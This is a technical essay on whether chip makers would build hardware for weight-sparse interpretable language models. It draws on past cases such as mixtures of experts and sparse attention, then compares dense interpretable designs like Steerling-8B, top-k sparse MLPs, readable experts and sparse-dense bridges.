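Sparse chips are also poorly suited to the start of training, because OpenAI's method begins with a dense network. If a sparse chip breaks even with a dense one at 20% density, as ESE does, a network whose density falls linearly over the first half of training would run better on dense hardware for the first 40% of the run. With Drori's exponential schedule, it would reach 20% density after about 12% of the run. The cheapest arrangement could be to start on GPUs and move the model to a sparse chip once most of the weights have been removed.

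## Past cases of hardware and algorithms shaping each other

No large customer yet needs a chip for models at 0.1% density. Whether anyone will mass-produce one depends partly on how chip makers respond to new algorithms, and several earlier cases offer evidence.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. One example is Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a programmable computer, which failed partly because nobody could make its parts precisely enough. The main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had deep convolutional networks and an efficient way to compute their gradients, but they lacked chips that could do enough arithmetic in parallel. In 2012 a team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats.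 A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker also predicted that the next few generations of chips or kernels would probably let unstructured pruning run efficiently. NVIDIA has since brought out Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, but its tensor cores still skip zeros only in fixed patterns such as 2:4.

The strongest objection is that dense networks may have won on merit. In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out this view, although they mostly side with Hooker. They cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that the methods that gain most from extra compute win in the end. Dense networks have gained a great deal from it. A shared hardware platform also lets every improvement help everyone and lets ideas compete on more equal terms.

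Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that the process reinforces itself. Nobody uses a different kind of hardware because compilers and tools don't support it, and nobody writes the tools because the hardware has no users. It is hard to tell whether an idea lost for this reason or because it was worse. We would need to know how the idea would have performed on a chip that suited it, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are difficult to model.

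The cases below can at least show whether the hardware or the algorithm usually came first. Useful points of comparison are whether the algorithm already outperformed its alternatives on existing chips, how much of the chip had to change, and whether that change left dense blocks intact.

### Convolutional networks on graphics processors

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising objects in photographs, on two GPUs made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Computer Architecture Today contrasts AlexNet with DistBelief, a Google system of the same year that trained networks on tens of thousands of CPU cores.

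A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image. Software can copy each patch of the image into a row of one matrix and each filter into a column of another, which turns the whole layer into a single dense matrix multiplication. GPUs were already good at dense multiplication, so AlexNet needed no new chips. In 2017, five years after AlexNet, NVIDIA added tensor cores, which made the same multiplications faster.

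The GPU's flexibility also mattered. NVIDIA had opened its graphics chips to general programming in 2007, so Krizhevsky could write his own kernels for them. Researchers can still write kernels for a GPU's general-purpose cores when an algorithm doesn't suit its tensor cores, but the algorithm then faces much stiffer competition than AlexNet did. AlexNet's rivals mostly ran on CPUs, whereas a weight-sparse model on the general-purpose cores competes with dense models on the same chip's tensor cores, which are 16 to 30 times as fast at 16-bit precision.

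### Narrower numbers

Neural networks tolerate rounding, so chip makers have added support for less precise numbers. NVIDIA's tensor cores began with 16-bit numbers in 2017, then gained 8-bit floating point with Hopper in 2022 and 4-bit floating point with Blackwell in 2024. Rubin performs 8.75 times as many dense operations per second at 4 bits as at 16.

Numbers stored in fewer bits were useful even before chips could multiply them faster, because they take up less memory and can be moved more quickly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halved the memory they needed.

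According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's next generation of models stores most of its weights in 4 bits, although existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek calculates that future chips could do these multiplications a third more efficiently. The format saved enough memory to be worth using anyway, and the models now give chip makers a reason to speed up the multiplications.

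This case required more new silicon than the other successes, because each format needs its own multipliers. But narrower multipliers are smaller, so more of them fit in the same area, and the tensor cores still process dense blocks.

Chip makers can also withdraw fast hardware for a number format, even one that many models once used, if they expect demand to move elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin's speed for 8-bit integers as 250 trillion operations a second, a seventieth of its speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

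### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts is the closest precedent for weight sparsity, because most of its weights are unused for any given token. A small gating network scores the experts, keeps the few highest scores, and sets the rest to zero, so the chip doesn't have to run the other experts.

The mixture-of-experts idea dates from the early 1990s, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues were the first to get large gains from it in deep networks, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching (choosing between different instructions), so the researchers designed each choice in their models to switch a large piece of the network on or off.

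Shazeer and colleagues also had to keep each expert's batch large. If each example uses 4 of 4,096 experts, a batch of 1,024 examples gives each expert one example on average. The chip then loads about a million weights for each expert and uses them once. They solved this by pooling examples from all their GPUs and from every position in the text, so that each expert received many at a time.

The gains came on K40 GPUs, which NVIDIA launched in 2013 and had not designed for this kind of model. The mixture of experts that used the least computation reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes through the training data, slightly better than the 34.7 of the best earlier model. It needed 6% as much arithmetic per word, excluding the output layer. Training took 15 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 59 hours on 32 for the earlier model, or about an eighth of the GPU time.

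In a larger test, one layer had 65,536 experts, and 99.994% of its weights were idle for any given word. Each GPU performed 0.72 trillion operations a second on the sparse model, compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion on models without experts, so each useful operation took about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. This hardware factor is far below the 100 inferred for scattered weights on an H100, even though the layer used a smaller share of its weights for each word than OpenAI's sparsest models do. The factor was lower because the layer's active weights came in dense blocks of about a million.

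By 2024, some of the largest models used this design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model they consider no more capable.

The new bottleneck was the network between chips, since a token's experts may be on different GPUs. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending DeepSeek-V3's activations over 50-gigabyte-a-second links would impose a theoretical limit of about 67 tokens a second for each user, even if the arithmetic took no extra time. The limit would rise to about 1,200 with the 900-gigabyte-a-second links in NVIDIA's GB200 racks, which each join 72 GPUs.

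Large experts also reduce how much network a chip needs. Suppose each token is a list of w numbers and each expert has d neurons. In *DeepSeek-V4*'s design, an expert performs 6wd operations per token, while the network carries w bytes in and 2w bytes out. The ratio is

6wd / 3w = 2d operations per byte.

With d = 3,072, the chip does 6,144 operations for each byte it communicates, enough for a well-written kernel to hide the communication behind the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that such a kernel made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. It also advises chip makers against adding network bandwidth beyond the point where the arithmetic hides the communication. If each expert had only one neuron, the chip would do two operations per byte.

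Rubin, which NVIDIA began delivering in 2026, has a feature designed specifically for mixture-of-experts models. To copy a matrix, a GPU needs a descriptor, a short record of the matrix's address and layout. On Blackwell, software keeps a separate descriptor in memory for each expert. According to NVIDIA, a program on Rubin can keep one descriptor for all experts with the same layout and supply each address in the copy instruction. This changes how the chip finds a dense block, but the multiplication is the same. The feature arrived nine years after Shazeer and colleagues' results.

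### Sparse attention

*Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2025) estimates that ordinary attention takes 70 to 80% of the time per token once a text reaches 64,000 tokens. Most earlier tokens matter little to any one query, so a model could skip them.

Many earlier methods chose tokens one at a time and were slower than their arithmetic suggested, because the chosen keys lay scattered in memory. Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, changed the algorithm to suit the GPU. For each query, their model does three things:

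1. It compares the query with short summaries of the text. Each summary covers 32 tokens, and a new one starts every 16 tokens.
2. It uses those comparisons to choose 16 blocks of 64 neighbouring tokens, and reads them in full.
3. It reads the latest 512 tokens in full.

Each group of 16 attention heads shares one set of selected blocks, so the chip loads each block once and multiplies it by 16 queries on the tensor cores. If each head selected its own blocks, the chip would have to load every block that any head in the group selected.

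For a text of 65,536 tokens, the chip reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 chosen tokens and 512 recent ones, a total of 5,632 entries. Full attention reads 11.6 times as many, and Yuan and colleagues expect decoding to speed up by about that factor. On A100 GPUs, they measured attention running 9.0 times as fast in the forward pass and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

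Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 27 billion weights, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse version averaged 0.456 on nine general tests, compared with 0.443 for full attention. On long texts it scored 0.469, compared with 0.437. It was also faster, on a chip that NVIDIA had released in 2020.

Within a year, DeepSeek had dropped the blocks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that selects 2,048 individual tokens for each query. An indexer, a small network that needs little compute, scores every earlier token using 8-bit arithmetic, and the main attention processes only those with the highest scores. DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model and continued training for about 946 billion tokens. The new model performed about as well as the old one and cost less to run on long texts.

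The choice is irregular only at the level of tokens, so it doesn't show that GPUs can handle irregular sparsity in general. Each token's entry is a continuous run of numbers that all the query heads share, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* says this sharing is necessary for an efficient kernel. Zhao and colleagues report that one token in DeepSeek-V3 takes 70,272 bytes of memory across 61 layers, or 576 16-bit numbers per layer, and V3.2 inherits this format. Each jump to a scattered address therefore gives the chip 576 numbers that it can use many times, compared with one number in a weight-sparse transformer.

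*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) argues that blocks are unnecessary and measures how fast attention runs without them. In one test on an H100 with 128,000 tokens of text, choosing individual tokens was as fast as full attention when the model skipped half of them, and 4.17 times as fast when it skipped 99%. Those results correspond to hardware factors of 2 and 24, including the time spent choosing tokens. Even with this overhead, the factor of 24 for scattered entries is lower than the factor for scattered weights, which is about 100 on an H100 at the same density.

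Later versions have combined sparsity with compression. DeepSeek-V4 merges the entries of neighbouring tokens before choosing among them. Some of its layers compress the text much further and read all of the result. For a million tokens of text, its larger version needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for past tokens. Some of this saving comes from lower precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also makes the indexer sparse, because scoring every earlier token takes a lot of computation in long texts.

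The approach has spread beyond DeepSeek. *LeanSparse* (2026) lists GLM-5, from another Chinese developer, among the models trained with sparse attention. Its method keeps most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attention entries in the host computer's memory and leaves only the indexer's keys on the GPU, which works because each query uses so few entries.

None of these models needed new hardware. Rubin now has features that speed up attention, including compression of attention scores, but they came after sparse attention was in use and operate on dense tiles.

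### An algorithm that adapted, and two failures

Mamba-2 shows how much an algorithm may have to change to suit the hardware. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, replaces attention with a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called a state. Each new token updates the state, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. But each number in Mamba's state fades at its own rate, and the resulting calculation doesn't suit tensor cores.

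In 2024 Dao and Gu designed Mamba-2 so that all the numbers in one head's state fade at the same rate. This restriction made the algorithm somewhat less flexible, but it let software divide the text into chunks, process each chunk with ordinary matrix multiplications on the chip's dense blocks, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. The core layer became two to eight times as fast on the same chips, which also made larger states practical. Mamba-2 remained competitive with transformers of similar size.

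Capsule networks did not adapt as well to the hardware. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton proposed replacing single-number neurons with capsules, small groups of numbers that describe an object's position and other properties. A capsule convolution multiplies many small matrices where an ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard explain why this ran badly. Programmers could get reasonable speed on a CPU, but accelerators depended on a small set of hand-tuned kernels, none of which fitted the calculation. The fastest option was to rearrange the data to suit existing kernels, which meant copying about 100 times more data than the calculation required. Tools that generate kernels automatically did not reliably solve the problem. In one of their tests, a kernel for an ordinary convolution was still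 eight times slower than it should have been after an hour of automatic search.

Better software helped somewhat. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used Tensor Comprehensions to make capsule training 2.2 times as fast on the same kind of hardware. AI-written kernels may now close more of these performance gaps.

Capsule networks may have failed even on hardware that suited them, though they are often cited as victims of the hardware lottery. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) found that trained capsule networks lacked the structure that was supposed to make them work, a tree in which capsules for parts feed into capsules for whole objects. They concluded that the design probably can't grow beyond toy problems. If so, a chip built for capsules in 2019 would have been a waste of money. For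 several years, slow kernels made it harder to find out whether capsules could scale.

The other failure was the Connection Machine, which Thinking Machines built for AI research in the mid-1980s. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors, and any of them could send a message to any other, so it could handle the irregular communication that sparse neural networks need. Hooker describes it as one of the few departures from general-purpose processors in that period. The company relied heavily on US military research funding and went bankrupt in 1994, after the funding declined. By then it had given up on custom processors, and its last major machine used standard workstation processors.

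Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main AI programming language of the time, lost their market in the late 1980s for similar reasons. Ordinary workstations had become about as fast and cost less. Computer Architecture Today attributes such failures to narrow markets combined with the rapid improvement of mass-produced chips. Today's AI chips are also improving quickly. NVIDIA's dense 16-bit speed rose fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, so a sparse chip that was four times better value than an H100 when design began could have lost its whole advantage by the time it went on sale.

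### What the pattern suggests for weight sparsity

The table compares the successful cases with unstructured weight sparsity. The last column shows the smallest piece of data that the chip can either process or skip.

| Case | Result on existing chips | Later change to silicon | Smallest piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, 2012 | Error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up | Tensor cores | Whole matrix |
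| Narrower numbers, from 2017 | Half the memory each time the width halves | New multipliers | Whole matrix |
| Mixture of experts, 2017 | An eighth of the GPU time | Faster links, simpler addressing | About 1 million weights |
| Sparse attention with blocks, 2025 | 9 times as fast in the forward pass | None required | 20,480 numbers |
| Sparse attention with single tokens, 2025 | Cheaper on long texts at similar quality | None required | 576 numbers |
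| Mamba-2, 2024 | 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba | None required | Whole chunk of text |
| Weight sparsity at 0.1% density | 28 to 50 times the serving cost of a dense model | A different kind of chip | 1 number |

In every successful case, the algorithm was already worth using on chips that people owned. Any new chips came later and kept the dense blocks. Unstructured weight sparsity, by contrast, is far from competitive on existing chips, needs a different way of moving data, and breaks up the dense blocks. NVIDIA's 2:4 mode is the closest example of hardware arriving before demand, and few developers used it.

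The possible reward is also smaller for weight sparsity than it was for mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts cut the arithmetic per word by a factor of 17. If the scaling fits hold at 0.1% density, weight sparsity would cut the cost of serving by at most a factor of 3.6, even on a chip with no overhead. Training would probably still cost more. Lower running costs alone give a chip maker little reason to redesign its products, so it would need customers who will pay extra for readable models.

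Changing the algorithm to suit the chip, as Dao and Gu did, is cheaper than changing the chip, but it may remove what makes these models interpretable. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at 0.1% density has about 4,200 nonzero weights. Grouped into 16 by 16 blocks, they would fill about 16 blocks, which would connect to at most 256 of the 2,048 neurons and leave the rest with no inputs. Each connected neuron would have at least 16 inputs instead of about two, and would share them with 15 other neurons.

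Sparse attention offers a more hopeful precedent. Its smallest piece shrank from 20,480 numbers to 576 in about seven months, once the method had proved useful and engineers had a reason to write better kernels. Weight sparsity could develop similarly if it first became popular at a density near 10%, where it may already be competitive for a single user. Wide use could then justify support for lower densities. But a piece of 576 numbers is still much larger than a single weight, and models at 10% density might not be readable enough to attract users.

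### Weaknesses of the comparison

These cases are few, and they were selected with their outcomes already known. They are also not independent, because NVIDIA made almost all the chips and one company, DeepSeek, produced most of the evidence on sparse attention.

Failures are also poorly recorded. Capsule networks are well documented because a famous researcher proposed them. A student who tries an unusual layer, finds it 50 times too slow and drops it after a week usually publishes nothing. This probably happens often, given how sharply Barham and Isard show speed falling outside the standard kernels, but nobody knows how many ideas were lost this way or how many of them were good.

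One part of the pattern looks stronger than it is because the failures are missing. An algorithm that needs a new chip to show any benefit will never appear in a list of successes if nobody builds that chip. The list will contain only algorithms that succeeded on existing chips, even if others would have worked well on suitable ones. The cases are therefore good evidence about how chip makers behave, but much weaker evidence about how well weight-sparse models would perform on a chip designed for them.

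## Interpretable designs that avoid irregular weights

Algorithms that did well on GPUs kept their computation in dense blocks, and several interpretable designs do the same. These designs keep the weight matrices dense and instead make the model's last step, its neurons, its experts, or a second model that is never deployed interpretable. Most of them cost far less than weight sparsity, but they make different, and often smaller, parts of the model interpretable.

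### Steerling-8B: labelled concepts before the output

The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, from scratch. It is a diffusion model that fills in up to 64 masked tokens at a time instead of always writing the next token.

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer passes its result, a list of numbers called the hidden state h, straight to an output matrix. That matrix gives every possible token a score, or logit. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

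h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a label, such as "Risk and Danger", and a direction K_i, which is a list of numbers as long as h. A small network estimates how strongly each concept is present, as an activation k_i between 0 and 1. The known part is the sum of all the k_i × K_i. Another 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way, with activations u_j and directions U_j, but start without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever the concepts do not capture.

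Because the output matrix is linear, the logit for token y is a plain sum:

logit(y) = Σ k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y,

where W_y is that token's row of the output matrix. Each term gives the exact amount that one concept added to or took from the token's score. In one of Guide Labs' examples, the user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contribute most to part of the answer. The final version uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, so a person can look through the whole list.

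The labels come from a pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and a trained annotator then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. Each label covers a whole passage, so training compares it with the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage, 1 − Π(1 − k_t), where k_t is the concept's activation at token t. Other loss terms train the unknown concepts to cover what the known ones miss, and discourage the two sets from carrying the same information.

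### What the concept module costs

All the added matrices are dense, so the module suits current chips. The known concepts need two tables of 4,096 by 33,732 numbers, or about 276 million weights, and the whole module makes up about 4% of the model. The module grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. The module's share is therefore about 89% at 10 million weights and should fall below 1% in the largest models.

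Guide Labs tested whether the module also makes models less capable by training next-token and diffusion models with and without it. For each of these four types, it trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets and fitted a curve to find the lowest loss. It concluded that the module causes a small, fixed offset for each type of model rather than a penalty that grows with scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had described an earlier version of the design as a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*.

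Guide Labs' data don't support the word "fixed", because the offset it reports is a change in the scaling exponents, and curves with different exponents don't stay a constant distance apart. In next-token models, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. In diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. Taken literally, these exponents would mean that concept models eventually overtake ordinary ones, but Guide Labs attributes the steeper slopes to its smallest concept models, which spend most of their weights on the concept library. Guide Labs also says the experiment covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it plots run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that the fit predicted, so the concept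 models do at least scale predictably.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. Steerling-8B scored about a tenth below that average, which is a good result for its compute. The comparison can't show how much the module lowers scores, because the models also differ in architecture and training text. Guide Labs attributes some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to other causes, such as too little mathematics and code in its main training run. A fair test would need an 8-billion-weight model that lacks the concepts but is otherwise the same. The compute figures also exclude the labelling of a trillion tokens.

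### Whether the concepts explain the model

The module describes only the final hidden state. The 32 layers that produce that state are as hard to interpret as those of any dense model. Guide Labs writes that its guarantee covers specific questions about an output, but not every neuron or attention head.

The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a more serious objection, arguing that training on concept labels means training the model on the same signal used to inspect it. Safety researchers warn against this because a model can learn to satisfy the signal without changing how it works. According to the post, Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if the listed concepts had no effect on its decisions.

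Guide Labs replies, in effect, that the concepts are part of the calculation. Setting a concept's activation to zero, with everything else unchanged, changes the logit by exactly that concept's term in the sum. Guide Labs treats the accuracy of the label as a separate matter. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make the label incomplete even though the arithmetic was right. A language model rated how well each concept's label matched the tokens that the concept promotes most, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

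That answers the objection for the last step only. The three parts of the split always add up to h, so the output matrix receives exactly what the layers below produced, whichever concepts the module identifies. If someone edited a concept and then recalculated the residual, the residual would cancel the edit. Guide Labs does put some pressure on the layers below by randomly dropping the residual during part of training. But when it removed the residual from a smaller model, the loss rose and stayed high, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The current design therefore loses little performance partly because it keeps a route around the concepts, which the version that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 did not have.

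In the finished model, the concepts account for 88% of the total size of the terms in the logit, and the residual accounts for the rest. The 88% includes both known and unknown concepts, so the known ones may account for much less.

Steering gives some evidence about whether the layers below depend on the concept directions. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers and checked whether the text moved towards that concept. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never activated, no matter how strong the steering was. Steering scored 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance and fluency, compared with 1.16 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, and the score rose to 1.15. The model can therefore learn to use these directions, but labels alone did not make the layers below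 depend on them.

### The Sparse Transformer: a few active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues make the inside of the layers more readable. In their Sparse Transformer, each MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Both weight matrices, V_in and V_out, are dense. With only a few neurons active for each token, each neuron has to specialise.

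They trained 35 small models on children's stories. The MLPs had M times as many neurons as the model had residual channels, for seven values of M from 1 to 64, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The final loss followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

which explained 94% of the variation. The ratio of the exponents is about 0.4, so the width must grow by about n^0.4 to make up for an n-fold cut in K. The formula has no term for loss that remains at any size, so it may not hold for models much larger than these.

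To measure readability, the researchers gave a language model the passages that most activated a neuron and asked it to describe what they had in common. The language model then used only its description to sort 20 new examples into ones that activated the neuron and ones that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Over 100 random neurons, the main sparse model (M = 32, K = 8) scored 0.866, and a dense model with equal loss scored 0.605. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons.

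Small groups of neurons could also account for single predictions. The researchers switched off every MLP neuron outside a chosen group and checked whether the model still gave the right word at least 95% of its usual probability. They found such a group for 14 of 15 test prompts, typically with 12 neurons. But they left attention intact, so these circuits are less complete than those in weight-sparse models, which also trace individual connections through attention.

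The dense model of equal loss had M = 4, so the sparse one needed an MLP eight times as wide. This fits the formula, which gives an increase of about 7-fold (128^0.4) if all 1,024 neurons in the dense MLP count as active, since a limit of 8 active neurons is then a 128-fold cut. The researchers' more encouraging figure, a 2.3-fold increase in width, covers only the cut from 64 active neurons to 8.

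### Why choosing the neurons is expensive

A chip can skip most of V_out, because only eight of its columns matter for each token. But it can't find the eight largest activations without first computing all 8,192 of them, which takes the whole of V_in. For one MLP, the arithmetic is:

| Model | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Dense, M = 4 | 0.52 million |
| Sparse, M = 32, no skipping | 4.2 million |
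| Sparse, M = 32, perfect skipping in V_out | 2.1 million |

Even on an ideal chip, the sparse MLP needs four times as much compute as the dense one. The ratio falls to about three if we include the attention weight matrices, which both models share. The TwELL kernels have the same limitation because they also compute a full matrix to determine which neurons are active.

One way to reduce this computation is to make the inputs to V_in sparse too, so that a chip could skip part of that matrix as well. If a quarter of the inputs were nonzero, the sparse MLP would need about as many multiplications as the dense one. In *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models with sparse inputs to every weight matrix. The quality gap between these models and dense ones narrowed as the models grew, but widened at an increasing rate as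 the activations became sparser. These results are more encouraging for moderate sparsity than for using 8 neurons in 8,192. The method was meant to make inference cheaper, but sparse inputs would still be hard to exploit on a GPU that processes many tokens together.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest mixtures of experts as another approach, since these models widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in compute. The analogy holds only if the model selects whole experts instead of individual neurons. If the router, the small network that scores the experts, scored each of the 8,192 neurons separately, it would do as much arithmetic as V_in.

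Suppose instead that the sparse model's neurons were divided into 128 experts of 64. Scoring the experts would take about 33,000 multiplications. Even if the eight most active neurons were in eight different experts, running all eight would take about 262,000 more. The MLP would then need a little over half the arithmetic of the dense one. But the router would have to predict which experts contain those neurons without computing the neurons' activations, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether it could. They also describe the active units in mixtures of experts as polysemantic, so such a model might not be as readable as theirs.

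### Experts as readable units

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) directly studied how readable experts are by comparing neurons in 12 existing models, some dense and some with experts. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, from the activations of only a few neurons. A single neuron was often almost enough in the mixtures of experts, while classifiers for the dense models usually needed several.

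The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

Part of this advantage could come from the method. The researchers report the best neuron they can find, and a mixture of experts has more neurons to search than a dense model that uses the same number of weights per token. Comparing models with about the same total number of weights largely removes this problem, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token, still did better than the dense model OLMo-7B. The method also raises a second concern that this comparison doesn't remove. The classifiers for an expert saw only tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

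Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed the residual stream most and asked a language model for a one-sentence description. Another language model used the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most of the several hundred experts scored above 0.8 out of 1 on this test. The experts had narrow roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or completing the names of chemicals.

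The researchers wrote new prompts for 30 experts in OLMoE to test whether the descriptions predict behaviour. For instance, the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" should activate an expert that promotes "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. When a prompt was meant for a different expert, the router left the original expert out 80% of the time. These measurements cover each expert's direct contribution to a word's score, which is weaker evidence than the effect of switching the expert off.

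A one-sentence description of an expert also leaves out a lot. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split activations into about a million features per layer, and more than half of the features in every layer had a single dominant expert. A layer has far fewer experts than features, so the average expert dominates many of them. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts have only one meaning, and they recommend treating the descriptions as tentative.

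These models need no extra training compute to be readable in this way, because developers already use mixtures of experts to save money. Some researchers have also designed the experts themselves for interpretability. MoE-X makes the neurons inside each expert fire sparsely and has the router favour experts with few active neurons. Monet divides each layer into a very large number of small experts.

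Gao and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of sparsity in a mixture-of-experts model with sparse weights in each expert. They suggest that such a model could have more nonzero weights without returning to superposition, because no token would use all of them. They have not reported training one.

Splitting a layer into experts could greatly reduce wasted multiplications. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, runs one for each token, and has nonzero values in 6.4% of each expert's weight positions. Each token then uses 0.1% of the positions in the layer, as in OpenAI's sparsest models. A GPU that multiplied every zero in the chosen expert would do about 16 multiplications for each useful one, compared with 1,000 if it multiplied every zero in the whole layer. Sparse kernels, which skip zeros, also work much better at densities of 5 to 10% than at 0.1%. However, the model could be harder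 to read if readability depends on how many connections each neuron has. With 2,048 inputs, a neuron would have about 131 connections, far more than neurons in OpenAI's sparsest models have.

### Bridges: explaining a dense model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues have tested another way to avoid deploying a sparse model. They train the sparse model to pair with an existing dense model and use it to study the dense one.

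A bridge connects the two models before each attention block and each MLP. Its encoder converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, using a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and its decoder converts them back with another matrix. Training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary loss:

1. The first penalises differences between the converted activations and the real ones, in both directions.
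2. The second runs the dense model up to one of the bridges, converts the activations and finishes in the sparse model. It penalises any difference between the resulting predictions and the dense model's own.
3. The third starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one, with the same penalty.

Ideally, any mixture of blocks from the two models would give the right predictions. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. To save compute, the researchers train only on mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

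They tested the bridges by steering the dense model. They found a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent something simple, and measured how its activation differed between two prompts. They then used the bridge to turn that difference into a change to the dense model's activations, and applied it at strengths from 0 to 1.

In one test, the channel recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The prompt contained a double mark, and the researchers changed the channel as if the mark were single. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, the channel was strongly negative on lines of code beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, and the researchers changed the channel to its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely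 to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

These results come from two hand-picked channels in four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. They are good evidence that the bridges can translate some features, but they don't establish that the dense model computes those features with the same circuit, because researchers can often steer a dense model with a direction taken from its own activations, without using a sparse model. A stronger test would use a sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake in the dense model. Gao and colleagues did find such a mistake with their bracket circuit, but the sparse model they used had no bridge to the dense ones.

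Bridges avoid the extra compute for serving, since users only run the dense model, but training still takes extra compute. A partner as capable as the dense model would need 100 to 1,000 times the dense model's training compute if both saw the same amount of text, and the mixed runs would add more. Training the partner on a narrow subject takes less compute. If it saw a thousandth as much text, it would need 10% to 100% of the dense model's training compute, but it would explain the dense model only on that subject.

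### How the designs compare

The cost column gives the cost relative to a dense model, or to an ordinary mixture of experts where the design already uses one.

| Design | Readable part | Cost | Largest scale tested | Fit with current chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept adds to the final scores | Module is 4% of weights, plus labelling; extra compute at equal loss unknown | 8 billion weights | Good |
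| Sparse Transformer | Single MLP neurons | MLP 8 times as wide; about 3 times the arithmetic with perfect skipping | 5 layers, 256 residual channels | Good for V_in; skipping in V_out is irregular |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | Approximate role of each expert | No extra training or serving cost | 30 billion weights for expert descriptions | Good |
| Weight-sparse experts | Possibly single connections within an expert | Unknown | None reported | Depends on the density inside each expert |
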